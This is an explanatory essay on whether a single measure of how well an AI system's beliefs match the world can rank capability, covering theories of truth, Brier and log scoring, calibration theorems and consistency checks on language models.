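# Correspondence to reality as a measure of AI capability: whether one number for how well beliefs match the world can do the work

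## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Correspondence to reality, as a measure of AI capability, is the idea that one number can express how closely an AI system's beliefs, predictions or internal model match the world, and that a system with a higher number can do more. The idea belongs to no particular school. Some writers call the match "coherence", which is confusing because most people who write about AI use that word for something else.

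Suppose two systems plan deliveries in the same city. System A correctly lists the river bridge as closed for repairs, and gives a 90% chance that the tunnel will jam at five o'clock, which it does on about nine weekdays in ten. System B lists the bridge as open and the tunnel as always clear. Someone who holds the claim will say that A is the more capable planner because its picture of the city is truer, and that seems right, since B will send vans to a closed bridge. But now suppose that A is wrong about the airport road and B is right, that A is still right about more streets overall, and that most of the parcels go to the airport. It's then much less clear which picture is truer, or whether the system with the truer picture is the better one to use.

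A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, such as the bridge being closed, and so can be true or false. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, like A's 0.9 for the tunnel. The environment is whatever the system acts on and gets information from, here the city and its traffic. The world model is the part of the system that represents how the environment is and how it changes. Capability is what the system can bring about across a stated range of tasks. The range matters because a system that plans deliveries very well may play chess badly.

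*The Useful Idea of Truth*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, gives an example in which an AI's credence is wrong but its world model is right. The imagined AI believes with 98% probability that it is daytime and cloudless. It also has a rule that in cloudless daytime its optical sensors will detect blue with 99.9% probability. Together, these imply that it should expect to see blue with a probability of at least 0.979. The computer is then shipped to another continent, where it is night and the sensors detect purple-black. The AI's credence was badly off, but its rule about daylight and sensors was correct and lets it work out that it must be night. Anyone who wants one number for how well this system matches the world has to decide how much weight to give its wrong belief about the time of day relative to its correct rule.

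The essay compares beliefs to a map and the world to the territory it describes. A belief is true when the two agree. A person who firmly believes that he can fly may step off a cliff because of the belief, but he would be saved only if it were true. The essay argues that an abstract notion of truth is worth having because it lets people state general rules. For example, an accurate map of a city makes you more likely to reach the airport on time, and nobody gets an accurate map by sitting in the living room with their eyes closed.

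### Two theories of truth

The map picture is an everyday version of the correspondence theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* defines the theory narrowly as the view that truth is correspondence to a fact, which Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore defended early in the twentieth century. More often the label covers any view on which truth consists in a relation to reality, and in that form it goes back at least to Plato and Aristotle. Philoponus, an early commentator on Aristotle, compared truth to the fit of a shoe, which is a relation between shoe and foot rather than a property of either. So nobody can grade a system's match with the world by inspecting the system alone. The theory also doesn't provide an amount of truth, since for Russell each belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there isn't. Judging from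 thousands of such verdicts that one system's picture of the world is truer than another's requires a rule for combining them, which the theory doesn't supply.

On the coherence theory, a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions, generally ones that people believe or would believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains that coherence must mean more than consistency. A street map is consistent with the mayor being at home and with the mayor being out, but both can't be true. More plausible versions therefore require that the set entail the proposition, or that the propositions help to explain one another. Russell objected that "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" also coheres with some set of propositions, and defenders reply that nobody believes that set. Another well-known objection is that nothing guarantees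 that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matches the world. Idealist defenders of the theory tended to hold that a belief is true to the degree that it coheres with others, but such degrees of truth don't help measure how well beliefs match something outside them.

*The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, another LessWrong essay, objects that the map-territory picture assumes an external world before anyone has a way of checking for one. It proposes that beliefs are true to the extent that they predict experience. A commenter answered with the Game of Life, a toy universe of N × N cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A list of N² ones and zeros for each time step describes that universe completely. A creature built out of the cells could never write the list out, but it could be 99.99% confident of rules that the list obeys, so the commenter argued that even the creature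 could talk meaningfully about the list. The essayist replied that the creature would still be inferring the list from inside the grid, and that this inference is risky to build on.

This disagreement matters less for measurement than it seems to, because both sides would grade a system by comparing its predictions with what was observed. They differ over things that are never observed. *The Useful Idea of Truth* describes a photon that has travelled so far that the expansion of the universe puts it permanently out of reach. The belief that the photon still exists no longer has experimental consequences, so predicted experience can't be used to grade it, but a correspondence theorist would still call it true. For most tasks such beliefs should count for very little in a score, though the essay points out that someone planning to send a colony ship over the same horizon would have reason to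 care about them.

### What writers on AI mean by "coherence"

The oldest of the four senses is consistency. For credences, this means obeying the rules of probability. A system that gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain is incoherent whether or not it rains. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea to chains of reasoning and distinguishes coherence from grounding and practical competence. It defines coherence as internal logical consistency, which can be checked without looking at the world, and grounding as correspondence between the reasoning and physical reality. The paper allows for systems that reason consistently without being grounded, and for systems that are grounded but can't act on what they know. If the second kind is at all common, it is harder to defend the claim that correspondence to reality measures capability.

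Making sense is a looser standard than consistency. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), one language model grades another's answers for coherence from 0 to 100. The grading instructions reserve 100 for answers with no hallucinations, but a few lines later they allow a completely incorrect answer to get 100. It is therefore unclear how the grader should score a fluent but false answer.

Other researchers call a system coherent if its behaviour serves one stable goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, ran a small survey in 2023 for a blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He doubted the common assumption that smarter machines will pursue their goals more single-mindedly. Four volunteers listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked these by intelligence, and six different people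 ranked them by coherence. The coherence question asked, among other things, how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as trying to optimise "a single fixed utility function", meaning one unchanging scale of what it wants. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

This is a pilot study, as Sohl-Dickstein says. The rankers all knew him, and they agreed fairly well about intelligence but disagreed wildly about coherence. He also asked them to judge intelligence while ignoring, as far as they could, how effectively an entity uses it, which excludes much of capability in the sense of getting things done. He acknowledges this and suggests that effective capability is roughly total capability times the fraction of it that the entity applies coherently. By that formula, an incoherent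 system with 10 units of ability that applies half of them coherently has an effective capability of 5, which is still more than the 3.6 of a coherent system that has 4 units and applies nine tenths of them coherently.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with a formula (Sohl-Dickstein is one of the colleagues). They put each question to the same model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into a consistent part and a scattered part:

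error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance summed over all questions ÷ error summed over all questions

Bias reflects how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance reflects how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for a model that picks the same wrong option every time and 1 for a model whose errors are all scatter. If a model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and its successor has an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance, the error falls by three quarters while error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.8.

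The experiments tested models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Even within a single question, responses longer than the median were much more scattered in their errors than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy. As the Qwen3 models got bigger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the models got bigger. They conclude that very capable AI will more likely fail by accident than by steady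 pursuit of a wrong goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, argues that the researchers keep slipping from the technical sense of "coherence" into the everyday one. In the technical sense, a broken model that gives the same output for every input is highly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely incoherent, although it is hardly ever wrong. Replying to the post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier one used "incoherence". *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the results would also fit an explanation unrelated to the models being tested. The finding about length looks solid, but extending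 it to the failures of superintelligent machines depends on trends in small systems continuing, as the researchers more or less say themselves.

In this work, the total error is the relevant measure of the match with reality because it measures how far a model is from the right answers. The ratio doesn't measure that distance, since it divides out the total error.

Coherence can also mean evenness of ability across domains, as in Fourati (2025), *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. The use at issue here, coherence as a match with reality, is unusual. Vieira (2025) comes close to it in *Toward Coherence-Driven Artificial Intelligence*, describing coherent "models of reality", but separates coherence from accuracy by claiming that the brain maximises coherence and does not minimise error. "Correspondence" is the better word for a match with reality, and it leaves "coherence" free to mean consistency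 among beliefs.

### Three premises

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence and found, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), that experts commonly treat it as a property of an agent interacting with an environment. The correspondence claim takes one part of that interaction, how well the agent's beliefs fit the environment, as a measure of the whole. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) offers a related but broader definition, in which accurate prediction is only one part. It defines intelligence as a capacity, within limits of energy, time and memory, to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness. A large random table doesn't qualify, however many states it contains.

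For the full claim to work, three things have to be true:

1. The match between a system's beliefs and the world is a well-defined quantity.
2. Researchers can measure it in an actual AI system.
3. It orders systems by capability.

The airport road is a problem for premise 1. Whether A or B has the truer picture of the city depends on whether we count streets or trips, and the premise requires a way of counting that isn't arbitrary.

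Premise 2 is easy to establish for a route planner that keeps its map in a table, because an engineer can read the table. A language model has no such table. Herrmann and Levinstein argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that the study of belief in these models lacks a unified theoretical foundation, and they propose four criteria that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. Without some test of that kind, a researcher who extracts a probability from a model can't tell whether it is the model's credence or only correlates with the right answer.

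Premise 3 has three versions of different strength, and people shift between them. The strongest defines capability as the match between beliefs and the world. A single possible system with true beliefs and no power to act on them is enough to refute it. The second version says the match reliably indicates capability, as a thermometer reading indicates fever. A few odd cases don't refute this version, but it needs evidence that, across the systems people actually build, those with a better match also do better at the tasks. The weakest version says accurate belief is one of several causes of capability, along with planning, speed, memory and the means to act. The rule about the airport is an example of this version, since it says an accurate map makes you *more likely* to arrive on time, other things being equal. The weakest version is very plausible, but it doesn't give a ranking, because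 other things are seldom equal between two real systems.

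## Scoring how accurate beliefs are

How well beliefs match the world is easiest to measure when a system gives a probability for each of many yes-or-no events and someone later records which of them happened. Weather forecasters have long worked this way, and much of the theory comes from weather forecasting. A route planner's 90% chance of a jam in the tunnel can be scored in the same way as a forecaster's 90% chance of rain.

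Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that grading schemes tempted forecasters to hedge, that is, to report whatever would grade well instead of what they expected. As a remedy, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that is still standard:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier's own formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. In his example it rained on three of ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 in the form given here.

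Log loss is the main alternative. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) credits it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. It looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log loss = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)

Log loss gives the same 70% forecast a penalty of 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. It has no upper limit, unlike the Brier score, which can't exceed 1. The penalty for giving a probability of 0.1% to something that then happens is 6.9, and the penalty for giving it zero is infinite.

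### Why these rules and not simpler ones

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster who wants the best expected score can't do better than report her real credence. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that her real credence is q and she reports p. By her own lights she will pay (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so she expects to pay

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

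Her report does not affect the last term, and the term before it is a square that is smallest only when p = q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that any report other than her real credence has a worse expected score. With log loss, her expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which falls as p rises towards q and rises once p passes q, so the best report is again q.

The plain gap between p and y is the simplest measure of distance from the truth, but it is not proper. A forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.3 expects a gap of 0.42 if she reports it honestly and 0.30 if she reports zero. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a worse case. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. If a person gives each colour a credence of 1/3, the gaps add up to 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. If she gives each colour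 a credence of zero, they add up to 1, so the plain gap ranks an absurd set of beliefs above a sensible one.

Levinstein points out that ordinary straight-line distance is improper too, and that propriety is hard to justify from the meaning of inaccuracy alone. This complicates any attempt to derive a correspondence measure from the idea of closeness to the truth. Two of the most natural measures of closeness are improper, and the usual philosophical arguments that consistent credences are more accurate depend on ruling them out.

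### What a Brier score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Take all the days on which a forecaster gave the same probability, p_k. Suppose there are n_k of them out of n, and that it rained on a share o_k of them. The average squared error within that group is

(p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k)

The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the frequency, and the second is the variance of the weather within the group. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, stop at this point and call the two parts, averaged over all groups, calibration and refinement. Murphy's version also compares each group with ō, the share of all days that were rainy:

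Brier score = Σ(n_k/n)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ(n_k/n)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

= reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a confusing name because it measures calibration error, so a reliable forecaster has a low reliability score. Resolution measures how much the frequency of rain differs between the forecaster's groups. Uncertainty is the variance of the weather itself.

Suppose three forecasters give the chance of rain for each of 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. The first says 30% every day. The second says 90% on every rainy day and 20% on every dry one. The third says 20% every day.

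| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% on rainy days, 20% on dry days | 0.031 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.031 |
| 20% every day | 0.01 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated but could have taken the number from an almanac. The one who says 90% or 20% is miscalibrated at both values, since it rained on all of the 90% days and none of the 20% days. This adds a penalty of 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.031. But those forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, so the resolution term cancels the entire uncertainty term.

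Miscalibration of this kind is easy to repair. With hindsight, anyone can change "90%" to "100%" and "20%" to "0%" and bring the score down to zero. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can do almost as well without hindsight by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the whole calibration error, whatever the weather. There is no similar repair for a forecaster who says 30% every day, because after relabelling, every day would still have the same forecast.

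Foster and Hart conclude that expertise lies in how a forecaster sorts days into groups, not in the probabilities given to each group. Suppose that rain nearly always comes in spells of exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this can separate days that follow a first wet day from days that follow a second, and about 90% of the days in each group will have the same weather. Sorting the days this way takes some knowledge of how rain behaves.

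The uncertainty term depends on the place and the season. In a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, always saying 1% gives a Brier score of 0.0099. That is far better than the 0.031 scored by the forecaster who could tell every wet day from every dry one, although the desert forecast requires no skill. Brier scores are therefore a fair way to compare forecasters only when they predict the same events, or at least equally unpredictable ones. A claim that one AI system has more accurate beliefs about the world than another means little unless it specifies the questions.

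### When two proper rules disagree

Suppose the questions are fixed and cover ten events, all of which happen. Forecaster A gave nine of them a probability of 99% and the tenth 0.1%. Forecaster B gave all ten 65%.

| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.100 | 0.70 |
| Forecaster B | 0.1225 | 0.43 |

A wins on the Brier score, but B wins on log loss. Nearly all of A's loss comes from the tenth event, where its loss is about 1 under the Brier score and 6.9 under log loss. If A had given that event a probability of 1.5% instead of 0.1%, it would have won on both. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls such disagreements "not uncommon" and gives an example where the two scores rank a pair of real forecasts, ASSA and MCSTAT, in opposite orders.

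A result by the statistician Mark Schervish explains where the disagreement comes from. For example, a shop might keep its stock in a cellar that floods when it rains. A flood ruins £100 of stock, and carrying the stock upstairs costs £25, so moving it is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 25%, the threshold for this decision. If the shop's credence in rain is below the threshold and it rains, the shop loses £75 more than it had to, and if its credence is above the threshold and it stays dry, it wastes £25. In general, for a threshold c and a possible loss of 1, these two mistakes cost 1 − c and c respectively.

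Now add up the cost of the mistakes over every threshold from 0 to 1, giving each of them the same weight of 2. If the event happens, a forecast of p leads to a mistake at every threshold above p, and if it doesn't happen, at every threshold below p:

event happens: ∫ from p to 1 of 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²

event doesn't happen: ∫ from 0 to p of 2c dc = p²

These are the two cases of the Brier score, as *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows with the same calculation. If the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)) instead of 2, the integrals are −ln p and −ln(1 − p), the two cases of log loss.

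Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of the losses from such simple decisions, and every such weighted sum is a proper rule. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much each decision matters. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares the weights, which are constant for the Brier score and grow without limit near 0 and 1 for log loss. Under log loss, a decision with a threshold of 0.001 has about 250 times the weight of one with a threshold of 0.5. Counting the percentage of right answers puts all the weight on the threshold of 0.5, so it doesn't distinguish a credence of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

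At thresholds between 0.001 and 0.65, A makes one mistake on the ten events and B makes none. Between 0.65 and 0.99, A still makes one mistake and B makes ten. A shop with cheap precautions should therefore rely on B, while someone who acts only when nearly certain should rely on A. About two thirds of A's log loss on the tenth event comes from thresholds below 0.1, which represent precautions costing less than a tenth of what they would have saved. Under the Brier score, those precautions account for about a fifth of the loss.

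Sometimes the choice of weights doesn't affect which forecaster ranks higher. At every threshold, the forecaster who says 90% or 20% does at least as well as the one who always says 30%, so no proper rule can rank the second above the first. But many pairs, including A and B, can't be ranked without choosing weights, so any single number that ranks every pair depends on that choice.

Philosophers disagree about how to choose a scoring rule. Many of those who value accuracy for its own sake hold that one rule is correct for everybody, usually the Brier score, while others treat the choice as a matter of personal values. Levinstein argues that the right rule for an agent reflects the decisions she expects to face. He adds that her overall score will usually combine different rules for different propositions, since she may take cheap precautions against floods and bet at even odds on football.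 Levinstein's view suits a measure of capability better than the others, because capability is also relative to a range of tasks. However, the tasks must be specified before a system can be scored, and its score will change if they change.

Schervish's result also assumes that the agent acts well on its credences. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explicitly assumes that the decision-maker sets each threshold optimally for the costs. A hospital system with excellent credences would still get an excellent score if it ordered treatment at the wrong threshold.

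### How little calibration takes

Calibration is a popular test of forecasters, and researchers also use it on AI systems, because anyone can check it from a record of forecasts and outcomes without understanding what causes the outcomes. But between 1982 and 1998, statisticians showed that a forecaster can pass the test without knowing anything about the subject.

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated. Dawid's forecaster starts with a probability for every possible course of the weather, obeys the rules of probability, and each evening gives the chance of rain tomorrow based on everything that has happened so far. Each day's error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. The forecaster's expected value for every error is zero, whatever came before it, so he expects the errors to average zero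 over a long run. The same is true of any group of days he picks out the evening before, such as the days when he says 30%. He therefore gives a probability of 1 to the prediction that it will rain on 30% of those days in the long run.

Dawid found this troubling, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it. Suppose the temperature is above a forecaster's median guess on 80% of days, year after year. A coherent forecaster has to put this down to bad luck, however long it goes on, because correcting his forecasts would mean departing from the probabilities he started with. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, replied that coherence was never meant to guarantee accurate forecasts. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent, even though his forecasts will soon turn out to be wrong.

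Dawid doubted that any set of starting probabilities could be calibrated whatever the weather did, but he left the question open. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none could. In the argument, an adversary controls the chance of rain and knows the forecaster's method, so he can work out each forecast in advance. When the forecast is 50% or lower, the adversary sets the real chance of rain 50 points higher. When it is above 50%, he sets the real chance to 100% minus the forecast. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on about 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%. The real chance never equals the forecast, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every value the forecaster keeps using.

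This adversary has to know the forecast before he acts. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, reversed the result by letting the forecaster draw his forecast at random. A forecaster who was going to say 50% can toss a coin to choose between 49% and 51%. The adversary may know about the coin, but he doesn't know how it will land, so he can't arrange for rain on exactly the 49% days. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises in the right way can bring his forecasts as close as he likes to the observed frequencies on any sequence of weather. According to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), later work by Kakade and Foster needed only to randomly round an otherwise fixed forecast.

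*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof. It treats forecasting as a game against an adversary over a fixed number of days. The forecaster chooses each forecast from 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and his loss is his calibration error. Suppose first that the adversary must announce his strategy, including the odds with which he randomises. Each day the forecaster can work out the chance of rain from that strategy and the weather so far, then round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over enough days, the frequency of rain at each forecast value is within about 1/k of that value, so his expected calibration error is at most 1/k.

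The second step uses the minimax theorem, which applies to finite games in which one side's loss is the other side's gain. If a player can keep his loss to some level against any strategy his opponent announces, the theorem guarantees that he also has one randomised strategy that keeps it to that level without the announcement. The forecaster therefore has a single strategy that keeps the expected calibration error at or below 1/k against every possible sequence. To follow it, he needs to know only whether it rained on each previous day.

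The forecaster does need a long time to become calibrated. Under Foster and Vohra's original bound, the total gap between forecasts and frequencies can grow in proportion to T^(2/3) over T days. The average gap per day then shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many days. Mathematicians are still trying to improve on this bound, most recently in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026).

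Adding checks to a calibration test catches some bad forecasts, but a forecaster who knows nothing can still pass. If the weather runs dry, dry, wet, wet and then repeats, a forecast of 50% every day is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days. It fails a check of only the days that follow two dry ones, because those are always wet. But Foster and Vohra report that for any list of such checks that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even the list of all checks a computer could run, some randomising forecaster passes every check in the long run. They also describe a more general theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. If a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, some forecaster who knows nothing will pass it just as reliably.

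These theorems show that such a forecaster exists, but not that he could do the calculations in time. Lance Fortnow and Vohra built a test that is quick to run but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if he can factor large numbers, which most experts believe no efficient method can do. So a tester may still catch an ignorant forecaster who has limited computing power. Proper scoring rules can compare two forecasters on the same days. As Foster and Vohra explain, they can't certify one forecaster alone, because the best achievable log loss depends on how unpredictable the weather is, which the tester doesn't know.

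Calibration has the advantage of depending less on the choice of scoring rule than resolution does, although a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a method calibrated by the Brier score is also calibrated by every other proper rule whose penalties have a ceiling. The theorem doesn't cover log loss, whose penalties have no ceiling. Comparisons of resolution can change with the rule. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom sorts the days at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by another proper rule.

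The same paper shows that if people take a calibrated forecaster's probabilities at face value when deciding how to act, then in the long run they could not have done better by switching to another action on all the days with a given forecast. This makes the forecasts safe to rely on but not necessarily informative, because a forecaster's probabilities can match how often it rains over a long record even if the forecaster can't tell wet days from dry ones. The shop with the cellar can trust the forecaster who always says 30%. It will carry its stock upstairs on all 100 days and spend £2,500, which is less than the £3,000 it would lose by leaving the stock in the cellar. With the miscalibrated forecaster who says 90% or 20%, it would carry the stock up only on the 30 rainy days and spend £750.

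## Whether consistent beliefs are closer to the truth

Scoring rules need outcomes, so nobody can score a forecast about 2028 yet. Consistency is much easier to check, because a tester can ask a system for its credence in an event and in the opposite event and immediately see whether the two add up to 1. If consistent beliefs were also closer to the truth, researchers could use consistency to measure how well a system's beliefs match the world without knowing the outcomes.

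The main reason to doubt that consistent beliefs are closer to the truth is the isolation objection. Consistency is a relation among beliefs, so it gives no reason to expect that any of them fit the facts. A route planner with a detailed map of an invented city could give consistent answers about streets and distances that were all false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* adds that any coherent system of beliefs could have rivals that are just as coherent but contradict it. The objection also applies to degrees of belief. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) quotes an example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which someone gives a coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails. These probabilities are consistent because they add up to 100%, but they don't match the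 coin's actual chances.

### What consistency guarantees

A theorem nevertheless connects consistency with accuracy. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Her score is the sum of the two squared errors, as in Brier's original method, so lower is better. She scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.50 either way, so she could have known in advance that they would do better.

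A picture shows why this always works. Plot her two credences as a point in a square, with rain on one axis and no rain on the other. Wet weather is the corner (1, 0), dry weather is the corner (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. Her score is the squared distance from her point to the corner that comes true. If she moves to the nearest point on the line, Pythagoras' theorem implies that the squared distances to both corners shrink by the same amount:

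guaranteed gain = (r + d − 1)² ÷ 2

Here r is her credence in rain and d is her credence in dry weather. When both are 0.6, the gain is 0.2² ÷ 2 = 0.02, the difference between 0.52 and 0.50.

Predd and colleagues proved a general version in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better however things turn out, and no set has that advantage over a coherent one. According to Pruss's summary in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), the result assumes a finite number of possible outcomes and a scoring rule that is strictly proper, continuous and a sum of separate scores for each event. Other researchers later dropped the requirement that the score be a sum, and Pruss replaced continuity with a weaker condition. The result can fail if the scoring rule is not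 proper. When the score was the plain gap between credence and outcome, the person who gave all three colours in the urn a credence of zero did better than the person with consistent credences.

The theorem shows only that for any incoherent set of credences, *some* coherent set scores better in every case. For credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the only such sets put the chance of rain between about 0.49 and 0.51. Credences of 0.01 in rain and 0.99 in no rain are also coherent, but if it rains they score 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.96, almost four times as bad as 0.6 and 0.6. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one coherent set to another, since each scores better than the other in at least one possible outcome.

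The guaranteed gain from making an inconsistent pair of beliefs consistent is at most 0.5, which is the gain for someone who was certain of both rain and no rain. The scores of consistent pairs range from 0 to 2, so most of the difference between a good forecaster and a bad one can remain after both have become consistent.

### Human judgement

Psychologists have disagreed about how good people are at judging probabilities. Dunwoody reports Kenneth Hammond's argument that they disagreed because they used different standards. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky mostly tested coherence, by comparing people's answers with the rules of logic and probability, and found systematic errors. Gerd Gigerenzer and others tested correspondence, by comparing judgements with events, and were more optimistic about people's abilities.

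A good example is the base rate, which is how common something is in general, such as the share of engineers in a group. Kahneman and Tversky gave people word problems with a base rate and a description of one person. Changing the base rate had little effect on the answers, although Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining the two, requires it to. Dunwoody and two colleagues instead had people learn from experience, by predicting one of two events on each of 200 trials with feedback. Participants could rely on the base rate or on a cue. They then made 100 more predictions without feedback. Those who had trained with a stable base rate followed it 56% of the time, compared with 37% for those whose base rate had kept changing. In a further experiment, people followed a changing base rate 69% of the time when doing so had earned 10% more, and a stable one 26% of the time when doing so had earned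 10% less.

These people used base rates when doing so helped, rather than simply ignoring them. The experiments can't separate accuracy from reward, because every correct prediction earned a point. Dunwoody thinks the two should be treated separately and proposes achieving goals as a third standard, alongside coherence and correspondence. That third standard is close to capability, so research on people already distinguishes the three things that the correspondence claim about AI tends to conflate.

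### Beliefs that support one another

Mere consistency is a weak requirement, and many philosophers want beliefs to support one another as well. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, compare two sets of scientific reports. In one, glaciers are melting, sea levels are rising and the sea surface is getting warmer. In the other, glaciers are melting, sea levels are falling and the temperature of the sea surface is about the same. Most people would find the first set more plausible. A simple way to measure this kind of support is

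overlap = P(all the statements are true) ÷ P(at least one of them is true)

Hartmann and Trpin divide the overlap by what it would be if the statements were independent. Suppose two statements each have a probability of 0.5 and are either both true or both false. Their overlap is 1, and if they were independent it would be 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or one third, so their score is 3. A score above 1 means the statements fit together better than independent ones would.

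A simulation tested this new measure and three older ones. It created up to 100 possible worlds with random probabilities, picked one as the real world, and generated sets of two to seven statements. It then checked how well each measure separated the sets in which every statement was true from the rest. All four did better than chance, and the new one was among the best.

However, the program also gave each statement a piece of true evidence that made it more probable. Hartmann and Trpin added this condition because fairy tales are highly coherent too. The simulation therefore shows that mutual support helps pick out true sets of statements when true evidence already supports each statement.

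Probability theory gives a similar answer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a bridge is closed, and two people who haven't spoken to each other both say it is. If each is twice as likely to say so when it is closed as when it is open, the first report raises the chance to 33% and the second raises it to 50%. If each is equally likely to say so in either case, the chance stays at 20% however many such reports there are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coherence can boost credibility but not create it from scratch. This result relies on the standard definitions of independence and credibility, which some philosophers dispute.

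### Checking language models for consistency

A language model gets most of its beliefs, if it has any, from text that people wrote about the world. This connects its answers to the world, so it makes sense to ask whether more consistent models are also more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with eight models of that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 from news stories, all about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. From these they built groups of logically related questions for ten consistency checks. They asked each question separately, so a model couldn't look back at its earlier answers and make new ones agree with them.

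For one of their measures of inconsistency, Paleka and colleagues calculate the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. For an event and its opposite, this profit is the guaranteed gain from the theorem, with log loss in place of squared error. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.01, which they set as the threshold for failing a check. By that standard, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed on more than half of the pairs of a question and its negation.

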